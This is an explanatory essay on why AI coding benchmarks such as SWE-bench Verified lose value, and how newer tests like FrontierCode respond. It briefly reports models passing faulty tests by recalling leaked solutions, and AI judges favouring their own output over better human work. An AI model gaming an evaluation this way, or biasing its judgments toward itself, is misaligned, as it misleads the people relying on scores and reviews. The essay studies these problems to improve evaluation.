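SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of an earlier test, SWE-bench. The original took problem reports from open-source Python projects, gave a model the code from before the fix, and ran the project's automated tests on the model's solution. Some of the tasks were impossible or unfair, so OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks and published 500 that passed in August 2024.

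At first, the best system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of them. A year later the record was 74.9%, and over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found an explanation for the slowdown other than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 82 of the 138 problems reviewed (59.4%) had material faults in their tests or descriptions. In 49 of them, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests, for example, called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. In both groups, a competent programmer could solve the problem as described and still fail the tests.

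Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would score 83.6% if it failed all of them and solved everything else. The record of 80.9% was already close to that. But some models could get past the faulty tests because they had seen the projects' later code in training. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory. Further gains could therefore reflect better memory as easily as better programming.

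The items had two faults that made each other worse, because a test that accepts only the original solution gives an advantage to any model that remembers it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, 18 months after publishing it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and draws on 41 software projects. Its designers keep 12 of these hidden, and 18 are commercial code. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It has since audited this benchmark too, using an automated system that reviews models' attempts and flags tasks that look faulty. Like its predecessor, SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of existing projects, so it can inherit tests written to check one particular change.

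### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Newer benchmarks deal with these faults in different ways. According to Berndt and colleagues, DeepSWE's designers wrote 113 tasks from scratch instead of adapting old fixes, so models had no published solutions to memorise. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what the software does, regardless of how its code is written.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, judges code by more than whether it passes tests. Every open-source project has *maintainers*, who decide which proposed changes to *merge* into the official code. They may reject a change that passes every test because it is hard to read, alters unrelated files or ignores the project's conventions. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A pass rate is therefore a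 weaker measure of whether the work is usable than it seems.

In version 1.1 of FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and set the criteria for each. Automated tests check some criteria, and an AI judge assesses others. The criteria are weighted, but a change scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. A change that breaks an existing feature scores zero even if it meets nine criteria out of ten, which is roughly how a maintainer would treat it.

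FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). That leaves much more room for improvement than SWE-bench Pro does.

FrontierCode still depends on how well its AI judge imitates a maintainer. In Epoch's November round, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so AI judges need regular checks against real maintainers' decisions. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from auditing them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified.

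### When to repair a test and when to drop it

No single score tells a designer that a test has worn out. These signs are worth checking regularly:

| Sign | How to check it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores near the ceiling | Compare the best model with the median one, and with the highest score possible without leaked answers | Add harder items, or use the test only for weaker models |
| Failures mostly due to faulty items | Ask experts to recheck the items that strong models fail | Fix the items if the faults are isolated, or replace the test if they come from the way it was built |
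| Gains that appear only with a tool | Run old and new models without the tool | Report the score as a system's, and rewrite any items that the tool now answers alone |
| High scores but poor real work | Mark a sample of real tasks by hand | Add the missing parts of the construct, or claim less for the score |
| Public items much easier than comparable hidden ones | Compare scores on the two sets | Retire the public items |

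To check for the first sign, Desai and colleagues excluded a benchmark if the gap between the top model and the median one was under 5% of the scale. This rule depends on which models are in the sample, and it can miss a test on which the leading models score about the same but the median model is far behind. Someone who cares only about leading models is better off comparing those directly. On a 500-item test, two models that score 95% and 97% are barely distinguishable, since the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 points at 95% confidence if the runs are independent.

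When scores stop rising, it can be hard to tell whether a test is too easy or its questions are faulty. Adding harder questions would not have kept SWE-bench Verified useful, because the designers would first have had to fix the old ones, and the leaked solutions would still have been in the models' training data.

Score gains that come only from using a tool are the weakest reason to retire a test, because they matter only if the tool now does the part assigned to the test-taker in the construct statement.

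Sometimes a test should be retired because a model has really learned the task. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its collection once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The task no longer separated the best models, but success on it had correctly predicted that Epoch could delegate the work, which is the most convincing kind of evidence that a test measures a useful ability.

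Outsiders often can't tell which of these situations a benchmark is in. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It passed one, judged three flawed, and couldn't assess the other four because it didn't have enough information.

### How fast tests wear out

Victoria took about nine years to go from its first CAS classes in 2001 to assuming in 2010 that every calculus student had a CAS. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. In six months, Epoch saw the best models go from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

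Victoria spent much of its time on work that AI evaluators can skip, such as training teachers and treating students fairly if they were partway through a course.

But some of that time produced evidence about the test itself, which evaluators need as much as examiners do. The parallel courses showed how students with different tools performed on the same exam. When a benchmark lasts only eight months, developers have moved on to another one by the time anyone finds out whether models with high scores do better work. Hume's first hiring test lasted about a year and a half, and without that time he could not have said that it predicted job performance.

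In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of its benchmark designers discuss how AI can speed up the development of new tests. That should increase the supply of questions, but it helps less with gathering evidence about what the scores mean, which depends on people doing, marking or using real work.

### What to keep fixed

Exam bodies write a new paper every year but mostly keep the same syllabus, question types and marking rules, so experience with one year's paper is relevant to the next. A benchmark designer can likewise replace the questions regularly and validate the method that produces them. If maintainers write tasks to the same instructions each year and FrontierCode marks solutions by the same criteria, evidence that one year's scores matched maintainers' decisions is some evidence that the next year's will too. It is weaker evidence than a fresh check, because models may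 learn to satisfy the criteria without doing better work.

The construct statement should change least. If a designer changes it to target whatever the newest models fail at, the benchmark will always look hard, but nobody will know what a rise in the score means. If the construct does change, the benchmark should have a new name.

A human standard is also worth keeping. Top players win an estimated 85% of games at the highest difficulty of Slay the Spire, and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%. That comparison will still be meaningful when every current model is obsolete, unlike a description such as "harder than the models of 2026 could manage". The human figure needs stated conditions, including time limits and tools, or it will be as ambiguous as a score labelled "with tools".

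The same study shows how a designer can replace a test's questions and still measure the same ability. The original game is nearly ten years old, and models may have read a lot about it, so Epoch also tested them on its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's highest difficulty and 17% in the original. The two rates aren't comparable because the sequel's top setting is easier, but the result makes it unlikely that the model's success came only from published advice about the old game.

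To equate later versions, the designer will need a small set of hidden anchor items, the old harness and at least one old model that still runs. The designer should also keep the transcripts and the marks for each item, including those from retired tests. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reviewing the problems that a model kept failing, which it could not have identified from overall percentages alone.
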